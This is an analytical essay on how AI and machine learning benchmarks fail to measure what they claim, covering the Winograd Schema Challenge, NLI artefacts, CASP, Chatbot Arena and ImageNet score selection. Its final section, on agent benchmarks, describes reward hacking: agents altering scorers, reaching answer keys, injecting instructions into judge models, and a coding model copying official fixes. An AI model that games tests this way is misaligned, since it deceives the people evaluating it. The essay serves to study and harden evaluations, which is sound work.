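In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a replacement for the Turing test that involves no deception. A program reads a sentence or two and works out what a pronoun refers to. The challenge is a shared task, a contest in which many teams run their systems on the same dataset and the organisers rank them by a single metric. The organisers also fix the right answers in advance, which avoids most of the trouble that the Loebner Prize had with its judges, but writing good questions turned out to be much harder than marking the answers.

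### How a Winograd schema works

Levesque's best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Most people understand both sentences without noticing any ambiguity. The challenge's name comes from a similar pair in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis on language understanding.

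Levesque thought a program would need common sense to get both sentences right, such as knowing that a thing must be smaller than its container. He used pairs to block simpler methods, such as always picking the noun nearest the pronoun, the subject of the sentence, or whichever noun is more common in English. Each of these rules gives the same answer for both sentences, so it gets one right and the other wrong. The organisers would pick one sentence from each pair at random, so any such rule would have a 50% chance of being right.

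A program could still look for an association between the changed word and one of the nouns, so Levesque added two more rules. The first excludes sentences like "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant. The second excludes "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. A valid schema had to be "Google-proof", meaning nobody could solve it by counting search results.

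*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) admits that these rules were vaguer than they looked. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper, had developed the challenge with Levesque. The rules didn't specify which body of text to count words in, and Google gives different users different results. Writing schemas was also slow. Davis wrote about three an hour, and the public collection never reached 300 sentences.

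Other researchers later found that 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard version broke the rule against sentences that can be solved by association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People often talk about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees. These sentences had a limited effect on scores, because a program that solved all 37 by association and guessed the rest would score only about 57%.

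### The 2016 contest

The software company Nuance sponsored the Winograd Schema Challenge, which offered a $25,000 prize. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz) describes two rounds. To win, a program had to score at least 90% in both and come within five percentage points of human performance. The first round had sixty unpaired pronoun problems, mostly from published books and articles. The second would have used real Winograd schemas, which were too much work to write for programs with no chance of winning. The organisers first tested the material on 21 people. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that their answers matched the intended ones 91% of the time. The organisers kept the questions on which people reliably agreed.

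The organisers also prepared for superficial strategies. Under the Winograd Schema Challenge's updated rules, a winning team had to explain in a paper how its program worked. If the committee found the explanation implausible, the team had to demonstrate that the program worked as described. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz add in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* that the organisers would keep the laptop of any potential winner that had used the internet and rerun the program at an undisclosed time.

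On 11 July 2016, four teams entered six programs in the first round of the Winograd Schema Challenge, and the best two each answered 29 of the 60 questions correctly (48%). Unexpected punctuation in the input files had caused errors in one team's three programs, and on corrected files the best score rose to 35 (58%). If every question had offered two choices, a program that guessed at random would have scored 35 or higher about once in eight attempts. Nobody qualified for the second round, so the contest never used its Winograd schemas.

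An entrant complains in a blog post, *winograd schema challenge 2016 results* (2019), that the organisers postponed the contest twice, changed the technical format three weeks before the deadline for posted entries, and set questions unlike the official practice ones. Kocijan and colleagues put more of the blame on the programs, most of which contained only the knowledge that the published examples required. They are probably right about the main cause, since no change of format would have brought these programs near the 90% pass mark. But one program lost eight of its sixty answers to the punctuation fault. A loss of that size hardly matters when programs are so far from passing, but it would matter a great deal in a test meant to show that a system lacks an ability.

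### How language models passed 90%

The organisers planned another contest for 2018, but the one in 2016 was the last. Researchers kept using the 273 public sentences as a benchmark, and language models soon did well on them. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so one way to resolve the pronoun is to replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and choose the version that the model rates as more probable.

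The best scores rose from 64% for an early language model in 2018 to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% in November 2019, a little over three years after the contest. In one trial on about half of the sentences, people scored 92%. The jump to 90.1% came partly from a stronger language model and partly from training on WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar sentences that Sakaguchi and colleagues had collected from paid crowd workers as a harder replacement for the old test. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 88% without any such training.

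These models passed 90% outside the contest, on sentences that had been online for years, and no committee examined how they did it. However, memorised answers probably explain little of the result, because the model that scored 90.1% on the public sentences still scored 85.6% on a version whose test questions came from an unreleased collection. Elazar and colleagues, whose work Kocijan and colleagues discuss, blamed lenient scoring, leftover cues and leakage from training data for existing models' high scores. When they corrected for all three, the scores fell considerably. Their analysis covered models with special training for the task, so it doesn't explain GPT-3's score.

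Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to interpret pronouns, a machine would have to as well, but models trained on enormous amounts of text did so another way. In 2022 they saw little evidence that language models had reliable common sense. Models have improved enormously since then, but a test that a model could pass without common sense in 2019 can't show that a later model has it.

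"Defeat" is slightly too harsh, though, because Morgenstern and colleagues correctly predicted that systems good at the challenge would also be much better at processing language in general, such as in translation. The challenge was a reasonable test of progress in language processing, but it did not test well for the larger ability its creators cared about.

In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Charles Ortiz, later one of the contest's organisers, was among those who suggested in 2013 that programs should also have to explain each answer. The organisers didn't require explanations because they saw no clear way to mark them. Results on later datasets suggest that requiring them would have made a difference, since models that chose the right noun often couldn't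 pick the right explanation from a list. But Kocijan and colleagues concede that if they had required explanations, they would probably have written a paper about how hard it was to mark them.

### Questions that give away their answers

Experts wrote most of the Winograd schemas. Other shared tasks needed far more questions, and their makers paid crowd workers to write them. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, researchers showed workers a premise and had them write one hypothesis of each type. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

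Adding a "not" is the quickest way to contradict a sentence, and adding a purpose, such as that the woman is supporting her family, is the quickest way to write something that may or may not be true. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) calls such patterns annotation artefacts and measures how much they reveal about the correct label. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, so it couldn't judge whether they followed from the premises. Guessing among the three labels would be right about a third of the time, but the classifier was right for 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sources.

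This changes how stronger systems' scores should be interpreted, though it doesn't prove that those systems relied on the same cues. A system that scored 75% on SNLI seemed far above chance but was only eight points above a classifier that ignored half of every question.

A second case is a 2018 task from SemEval, a regular series of shared tasks. Each problem gave a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are the unstated assumptions that connect a reason to a claim. For example, the claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the task, reported that some early models did little better than guessing, and concluded that nobody could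 solve it by "simply looking at the occurring words or phrases".

In *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018), Niven and Kao describe their entry, which scored 64%. When they removed the claim from the input, the score fell only slightly, so they doubted that their system had learned the task at all. A year later, Google's language model BERT reached 77% in its best run, three points below the average for people without training. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Niven and Kao traced this result entirely to cues in the wording, the strongest being the word "not" in a warrant.

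To show this, they added a copy of every problem with the opposite claim, so that the other warrant became the right one. For example, if all other search engines redirect to Google, then Google *is* a harmful monopoly, even though people can choose not to use it. With both versions in the dataset, "not" appears equally often in right and wrong warrants, much as Levesque's pairs cancel any cue outside the changed word. BERT's score dropped to about chance.

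The task's creators nearly found this themselves. In 2017 they added the same kind of mirrored problems to their training data, and their models did no better than random guessing. They took this as evidence that the task was hard, but it was also a reason to suspect the original problems. That their early models hadn't found a shortcut was weak evidence that none existed.

Annotation artefacts are still a problem, though BERT is long out of date. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the words that most strongly give away contradictions in SNLI. Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers that see only half of each question also do well when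 language models wrote the questions. A classifier trained on one model's questions worked better on other models' questions than on SNLI, so different models may leave similar cues.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) examined construct validity more broadly by reviewing 445 articles from leading conferences. It found a pressing need for shared standards, and warned that when a task is only weakly linked to the ability it stands for and nobody notices, the result can be unfounded scientific claims and policies. Its checklist for benchmark makers can prompt them to state why their task measures the ability, which Kocijan and colleagues say they rarely do, but it can't establish whether the reason is correct. The Winograd organisers had already given a reason, arguing at length for the link between pronouns and common sense.

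### Three ways to check a test

Researchers now routinely use the half-question experiment to check a dataset, and call it a partial-input baseline. A high score proves that half of the question contains cues to the answer. A low score is much weaker evidence that there are no cues, because the classifier may be too crude to find them, or they may lie in the combination of the two halves. For instance, a hypothesis that repeats most of the words in its premise is often implied by it, but a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can't detect the repetition. A partial-input baseline also can't show whether a particular system used the cues.

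Contrast sets test the system itself. An expert makes small changes to a question so that the right answer changes, and the system gets credit only if it answers every version correctly. A Winograd schema is a contrast set with two versions, although the organisers planned to use only one sentence from each pair. Scoring whole pairs is stricter, because a program that guesses gets 50% of single sentences right but only 25% of pairs, and one that gets 90% of single sentences right may get as few as 80% of pairs. A system that gets only one version of a pair right has probably relied on something other than the detail that changes the answer. But a perfect score shows only that the system can handle the changes somebody thought to make, and good changes take as much expert time to write as Davis's schemas did.

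Adversarial filtering is faster because it removes questions automatically. To filter WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. They trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, discarded sentences that more than 75% of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process, which left about 12,000 sentences.

The questions that survived the filter were hard for those classifiers, but some were bad questions. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tables, or the tablecloths, "were square", so the sentence itself gives the answer. The filter also often deleted one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining sentences had no partner, so the filtering had partly undone Levesque's original protection against shortcuts. The questions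 also didn't stay hard for long, as the best score rose from 79% to 91% in about two years, compared with 94% for people.

### CASP, a shared task that held up better

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and working out that shape in a laboratory can be slow and difficult. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested how well computers can predict it. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures are unpublished or about to be determined. They release only the amino acid sequences, and entrants typically have three weeks to submit predictions. Independent assessors then compare these with the laboratory results.

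An entrant therefore can't find the answers online or train on them, and often nobody knows them yet. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* adds that the assessors don't know whose predictions they are marking. According to the organisers' page for the 2026 round (CASP, 2026), assessors can't compete in the part they judge, and entrants must not contact them directly. Entrants must also describe their methods. Assessors can introduce new metrics, but where possible the results also include the previous round's criteria, to show what difference the change made.

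In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 did far better than any earlier entrant in CASP, which scores the match between a predicted and a measured protein structure from 0 to 100. Because of measurement errors, about 90 is normally the highest score one can expect. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, report that the best predictions exceeded 90 on about two-thirds of the 96 targets, and that another group beat AlphaFold2 on only four. Laboratories also used the predictions to solve three difficult structures and correct a mistake in another.

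Secrecy and independent assessors kept the contest fair, but I think the more basic reason it succeeded is that its task is very close to the ability it measures.

 Someone who needs a protein's structure can use a good prediction directly, whereas nobody needed a machine to interpret pronouns in sentences about suitcases.

In one part of CASP, the task was further from its purpose and the results did mislead. Some entrants compete to estimate how accurate other teams' predictions are, and the best methods seemed good enough to be useful. In 2020 the CASP community applied such methods to predictions for ten coronavirus proteins with unknown structures, and the methods largely disagreed. Laboratories later determined two of the structures, and AlphaFold's predictions were by far the most accurate. Only one method had ranked an AlphaFold prediction first, and for only one protein. Entries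 had been blind and assessors independent throughout, but the problem emerged only in a trial under realistic conditions, so these protections don't guarantee construct validity.

The organisers have kept adjusting the contest. They used to tell entrants how many copies of each protein a complex contained, which a working scientist may not know. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers withheld this at first in 2024, and that many groups worked it out anyway for about 70% of the targets. Scores for single proteins had by then stopped improving, probably because they had reached the limit set by laboratory error. The 2026 round therefore concentrated on areas where methods still failed, including complexes of antibodies with their targets. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang,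 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including immune complexes. However, a ranking doesn't show how close the predictions came to the real structures.

CASP's independence has limits too. In July 2025 a forum user, boboviz (2025), quoted a report by the news site STAT that Google DeepMind would fund CASP for about a year with a one-time gift. The gift would make a past winner one of the contest's funders, although the rules on who may assess whom still apply.

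A test of dangerous ability can copy several of these features. A developer can hand the marking to people who have no stake in the result and don't know which participants had help from a model. When it changes the criteria, it can still report results under the old ones. For cyberattacks, testers can use unpublished software flaws and check whether the model's attack works. Biology is harder, because new questions about weapons may themselves be dangerous, and nobody can check the answers by carrying out an attack. Testers can use unpublished results from harmless experiments instead, though this widens the gap between the proxy test and the criterion. CASP's practice of publishing all the entries would be reckless in either field. Every CASP team also wants its system to do as well as possible, and a test of dangerous ability can't reproduce that motive.

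A developer that used short written questions as a proxy for the ability to carry out an attack would repeat the Winograd organisers' mistake. The WinoGrande filter made its test harder by deleting questions that simpler classifiers could answer. If the developer then deleted the questions its current model could answer, the model could appear to be below the threshold largely because of the deletions.

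## Chatbot Arena and the effect of repeated submissions

Chatbot Arena avoids the difficulty of writing good questions by letting the public supply them. University researchers launched the site in 2023 (it later became LMArena and is now called Arena). A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena counts a vote only if the visitor casts it before learning which models answered.

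A high rank is valuable publicity for an AI company, and the margins are small. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points out that people publicly discuss leads of only 5 to 20 points.

### How votes become scores

Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for estimating strength from paired comparisons. If two AI models have scores $R_i$ and $R_j$, the method assumes that

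$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

A computer then finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. Two models with equal scores should each win half of their battles against each other. A model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. The method can compare two models that have never met, as long as shared opponents connect them.

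The method assumes that each model's strength is a single number and that each score is an unbiased estimate of it. Neither assumption is reliable if a company can submit many versions of a model and choose which score to publish.

### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and a model with that name appeared in second place on the leaderboard, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software developer Simon Willison reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* and then corrected himself. He had missed that Meta's announcement attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the model people could download.

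Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Verge Today, a Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants".

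Arena then ranked the version that Meta had actually released. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reproduces a user's post that put it in 32nd place. The model was better than that rank suggests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models the research group was then tracking on an index that combines many benchmarks.

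The score of 1417 may well have been accurate for the experimental version, since voters did prefer its answers. But it was weak evidence about the model Meta released, and voters' preference for a chatty style is at best a loose proxy for ability.

### 27 private versions

Meta had tried many other versions on the site. The main account is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on two million battles and covers 243 models from 42 providers. Arena's public data left out private tests, so the researchers collected another 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, asking both models in each battle who had trained them. Arena automatically discards the vote when a model reveals its identity, so the survey didn't affect any model's score.

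Models with codenames such as "gaia", "flywheel" and "deep-inertia" answered that they came from Meta. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta versions in those three months, compared with 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Meta then made one version public, and it ranked second.

To find out how much a company could gain from multiple tests, the researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere, where several of them worked. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger Aya model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

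Arena objected that the gap was statistical noise, since the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals (it gives the lower score as 1054). That's correct. With intervals as wide as those the researchers report, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a company can exploit that noise by testing several versions and publishing only the highest score. Cohere could have published 1069 and left out 1052, and nobody would have known that the higher score was due to luck.

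### The arithmetic of choosing the best score

Best-of-N selection means testing N versions and reporting only the most convenient score. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 10 points. Some versions will score too high and some too low, and the average will be about right. The highest score will usually be too high, because it is the one that chance raised the most.

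If N errors are independent and each has a chance $F(x)$ of being below $x$, the chance that all of them are below $x$ is $F(x)^N$. That chance shrinks as N grows, so the largest error tends to get larger. The table applies the formula to normally distributed errors with a standard error of 10 points.

| Equal versions tested | Average error of the highest score | Average error of the lowest score | Chance that the highest is at least 20 points too high |
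|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | +6 | −6 | 4% |
| 10 | +15 | −15 | 21% |
| 27 | +20 | −20 | 46% |
| 50 | +22 | −22 | 68% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few versions, so a company doesn't need Meta's resources to benefit. Going from one version to ten adds 15 points, but going from 27 to 50 adds only about two.

A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a new model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calculates the standard error against evenly matched opponents as about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. It falls to 10 points after about 1,200 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

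The column for the lowest score matters more for dangerous capabilities. A developer that tests ten equally capable checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) and reports the lowest score understates their ability by as much as the best-of-ten company overstates it. The same applies to repeated runs of one model. If a model has a 55% chance of succeeding at each of 100 tasks and the threshold is 50 successes, a single run will fall short about 13% of the time. The lowest of five runs will fall short about half the time, even though the model is just as capable and each run was conducted honestly.

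Reporting the highest of the five runs would also be biased, but toward caution. If the runs differ in prompts or tools, the highest score may be the most informative, because the lower ones may only reflect weaker elicitation.

### How large was the effect on Arena?

Arena argued that private testing had a small effect, a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For 50 identical models with that many votes, Singh and colleagues' approximation gives a gain of about 18 points, while the exact average for their standard error is 14. The two sides are therefore only a few points apart on identical models.

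Arena and Singh and colleagues disagree much more about versions that really differ. Arena complained that a simulated gain of more than 100 points came entirely from an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. The choice matters a great deal, and nobody outside the companies knows the right value. In one example, Singh and colleagues assume that the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 3,000 votes each, the best of 27 such versions would score about 42 points above the average version. About four of those points would be luck, and the other 38 would be a real difference in how much voters like the chosen version.

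Arena concludes that any sizeable gain has to come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is "a good thing". That defence is reasonable as long as the company releases the winning version. Meta's experimental version was probably better at winning votes, but Meta released a different one. A rival that had tested only one version would also have fallen in the ranking, even if its team and method were no worse.

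Private tests bring companies data as well as scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, whereas 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had received less than 30% between them. To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data, then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The win rate against a Llama model was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the two copies trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the one trained without it.

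Arena replied that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't establish how much the data would help on the live site. It's still good evidence that companies can train for this kind of test without improving a model more generally. People also repeat prompts, and about 7% of those that Cohere's models received through Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

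### What Arena changed

Arena denied that it had favoured anyone. It wrote that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. But it promised to state explicitly that companies could test multiple versions. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the new model's score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

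Fresh votes are a good remedy for luck, because luck in the earlier votes doesn't carry over to new ones. How quickly they correct a score depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. If it pooled them with the new ones, a 20-point error from the first 1,200 votes would shrink to about 7.5 points after 2,000 more. But the cut-off was too generous, because a company that tested exactly ten versions would have avoided the label, and the top score among ten equally good versions is already about 15 points too high.

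Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, drops the cut-off. If Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it now marks the model's score as preliminary until "enough" fresh votes arrive, though the policy doesn't give a number. Once a public model's test has begun, nobody can stop it or withhold the score.

Another rule addresses the Llama 4 problem by requiring a company that releases a model early on Arena to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it will release to the public. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

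Companies may still test several versions anonymously, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. The policy doesn't require them to disclose how many they tried. Without that number, readers can't correct a preliminary score for selection.

### Baidu and the ImageNet limit

Contest organisers had dealt with repeated submissions ten years earlier. The ImageNet challenge tested how well programs could recognise what was in a photograph. Teams sent their programs' answers to a server, which marked them against hidden labels. To stop teams from learning too much about these labels, the organisers posted a notice on the server's page: "Please note that you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week."

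In early 2015 the Chinese company Baidu announced a record error rate of 4.58%. The Register (2015) gives Google's rate as 4.8% and Microsoft's as 4.94%. The organisers then found that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, including more than 40 in five days. A limit of two a week would have allowed about 48 over the whole period. ImageNet (2015) explained that a team that can test many similar programs can pick the luckiest and use the test data to guide its research. The organisers asked Baidu to stay out of the challenge for twelve months.

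Ren Wu, who had signed the team's apology, later defended the team's submissions in a statement quoted by AIwire (2015). He argued that "you" in the rule meant one person, since a limit on teams would have said "your team". The paper had five authors, so on his reading they could have made about 260 submissions. The wording allows that reading, but it would make the rule nearly pointless, because a company could raise the limit by adding authors. Baidu didn't support this defence. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the company dismissed the team's lead scientist after finding that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit.

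The test set had 100,000 images, so an error rate of about 4.6% has a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. If the 200 submissions had come from equally good programs with independent errors, the luckiest program's measured error rate would have been about 0.18 points below its true rate. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.22 points. Selection probably helped by less than 0.18 points, because similar programs tend to get the same images wrong. The benefit of letting the test data guide research is harder to estimate, so nobody can say whether Baidu would have held the record if it had followed the rules.

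### The Ladder

A limit on submissions is easy to evade with extra accounts, and it slows down honest teams. A few months before the Baidu dispute, *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed instead to limit what each submission reveals. Under this method, the leaderboard publishes a team's new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

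Suppose the margin is one percentage point and a team's best score is 80%. The team makes a small change and scores 80.4% on the hidden data. The leaderboard still shows 80%, so the team doesn't find out whether the change helped, and it can't accumulate dozens of tiny improvements that are really just luck. A version meant for real contests automatically adjusts the margin to the statistical noise in the comparison.

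Blum and Hardt tested the method with an attack that requires no skill. The attacker submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that happen to score above 50%, and combines them by taking the majority answer to each question. Each of these submissions matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and combining them adds up these small advantages. In the simulation, 4,000 of the 12,000 questions counted towards the public leaderboard. The combined entry scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

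They ran the attack on the Ladder and on the usual method of Kaggle, a prediction contest website that publishes nearly exact scores. Kaggle's scores quickly became inflated, whereas the Ladder's stayed close to the truth. Under Kaggle's method, the error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 can make it ten times as large. The same increase raises the guaranteed limit on the Ladder's error by only about a quarter.

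Extra accounts weaken this protection too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds, so a team with 30 accounts would force the organisers to use about 30 times as much data. Blum and Hardt also describe a stricter version that compares each entry with all teams' scores on the leaderboard, so it doesn't matter who owns the account.

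The Ladder is also useful for testing dangerous capabilities because it always displays the best score so far. An entrant who wanted to look weak couldn't replace a high score by submitting again.

### Evidence that reuse does little harm

Reusing test data has often done little damage to contests, although in theory it should make their results unreliable. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, warns that the measured error rate of a program chosen for its test result will be too low, "sometimes substantially". Recht and colleagues collected new images for ImageNet in 2019, after researchers had reused the old ones for years, and found that models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets. Roelofs and colleagues examined about a hundred Kaggle contests, which hold back some of their data for the final ranking. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) summarises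 their result as little evidence of substantial overfitting, where scores reflect the particular test data rather than real skill.

These results surprised people who knew the contests well. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), written by Kaggle staff, says they were "deeply surprised" that overfitting was not the main issue. They have an interest in defending contests, but the finding went against their expectations. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) is slightly less reassuring. It looks at researchers' searches for the best settings for a learning program, and whether choosing by the score on reused data leads to settings that do worse on new data. This happened in about 40% of searches.

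Blum and Hardt offer a plausible explanation for the good results. A researcher who changes course only when a new score is well above the previous best is already following the Ladder's rule, even if the leaderboard publishes every score. They also reran a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's method, and the contest had little overfitting to prevent.

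Large test sets also help, as the ImageNet figures show. An Arena score based on 1,200 votes is much noisier relative to the gaps between models, so the ImageNet and Kaggle studies don't contradict the concern about private testing on Arena. They do suggest that the number of submissions is a poor measure of how misleading a leaderboard is, since two hundred submissions to a test with very little noise may do less harm than ten to a noisy one.

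The ImageNet evidence also concerns how models rank. If every model scored ten points lower on new images, the ranking would stay the same and a contest would still have the right winner. But a capability threshold compares one model's score with a fixed mark, so the same error in every score would still put some models on the wrong side of the mark.

A developer would repeat the Llama 4 mistake if it ran its threshold tests on one version of a model and released a more capable one. If it tested ten versions and reported only the lowest score, an outsider who didn't know about the other nine couldn't tell that the result was too low.

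## Agents that exploit the test: eight benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol

Companies on Chatbot Arena could only choose among scores that voters had produced, but an AI agent can sometimes change the score. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work on a task over many steps. An agent benchmark gives the agent a task in a computer environment, and a scoring program checks the result. A chatbot answering exam questions can't reach the answer key, but an agent that can open files and run programs may find the key or alter its own marks. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing the intended task.

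Tests of cyberattack and AI research ability often take this form, so the same weaknesses can affect decisions about capability thresholds.

### Perfect scores without solving a task

In April 2026, researchers at the Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight widely used agent benchmarks. Their program looked for ways to score highly without attempting the tasks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the program scored 100% on five benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer.

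A month later the team described a larger audit in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They used BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent through three steps. The agent first sets up a benchmark and maps every point where the scorer handles something the tested agent controls. Then it checks those points for known kinds of fault. Finally, it writes an exploit and refines it to work on as many tasks as possible. The exploit has to run the benchmark in the official way, using only information a model could see and actions it could take during a normal test.

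BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks and scored below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench, a collection of varied tasks. The table gives the main fault in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Field | Tasks | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | software engineering | 500 | scorer trusts results the agent can alter |
| SWE-bench Pro | software engineering | 731 | agent and scorer not separated; scorer trusts results the agent can alter |
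| FrontierSWE | software engineering | 17 | agent and scorer not separated; scorer trusts results the agent can alter |
| MLE-Bench | machine learning | 75 | answers within reach; gaps in the scoring rules |
| SkillsBench | coding | 88 | agent and scorer not separated |
| Terminal-Bench | command line | 89 | agent and scorer not separated |
| OSWorld | desktop computing | 369 | scorer trusts results the agent can alter |
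| WebArena | web browsing | 812 | answers within reach; weak answer matching |
| NetArena | computer networks | 5,030 | scorer runs material the agent wrote |
| AgentBench | mixed | 903 | scorer runs material the agent wrote |

When the agent and the scorer share an environment, anything the agent changes there can affect its score. Weak matching means the scorer checks for something easier to produce than a right answer, such as a keyword. Wang and colleagues list two other faults, neither of which was the main problem in any of the ten benchmarks. A language model used as a judge may follow instructions hidden in the answer it is scoring, and an agent may have more permissions than its task requires.

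The audit found 219 faults, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The number of faults is therefore a poor guide to how bad a benchmark is, because one fault shared by every task can give a cheating agent a perfect score, while dozens of single-task faults barely change what it can score.

The audit result for OSWorld rose from 73% in April to above 90% in May, probably just because the search for exploits was better in the second audit. If so, the first audit understated the problem. A failed attempt to break a test is only weak evidence that the test is secure.

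### Exploitable and exploited

The audits show that an agent could score highly on these benchmarks without the ability they are meant to measure, but not that any company's published score came about that way. BenchJack had instructions to cheat, while companies normally tell their agents to solve the tasks. A score of 100% on a hard benchmark would also attract suspicion, so the more realistic worry is a score that cheating has partly inflated.

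Wang and colleagues cite the case of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a published score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying official fixes from the software's stored history. Excluding those answers would lower its score to about 61%, which is probably too low, since the model might have solved some of those problems without copying.

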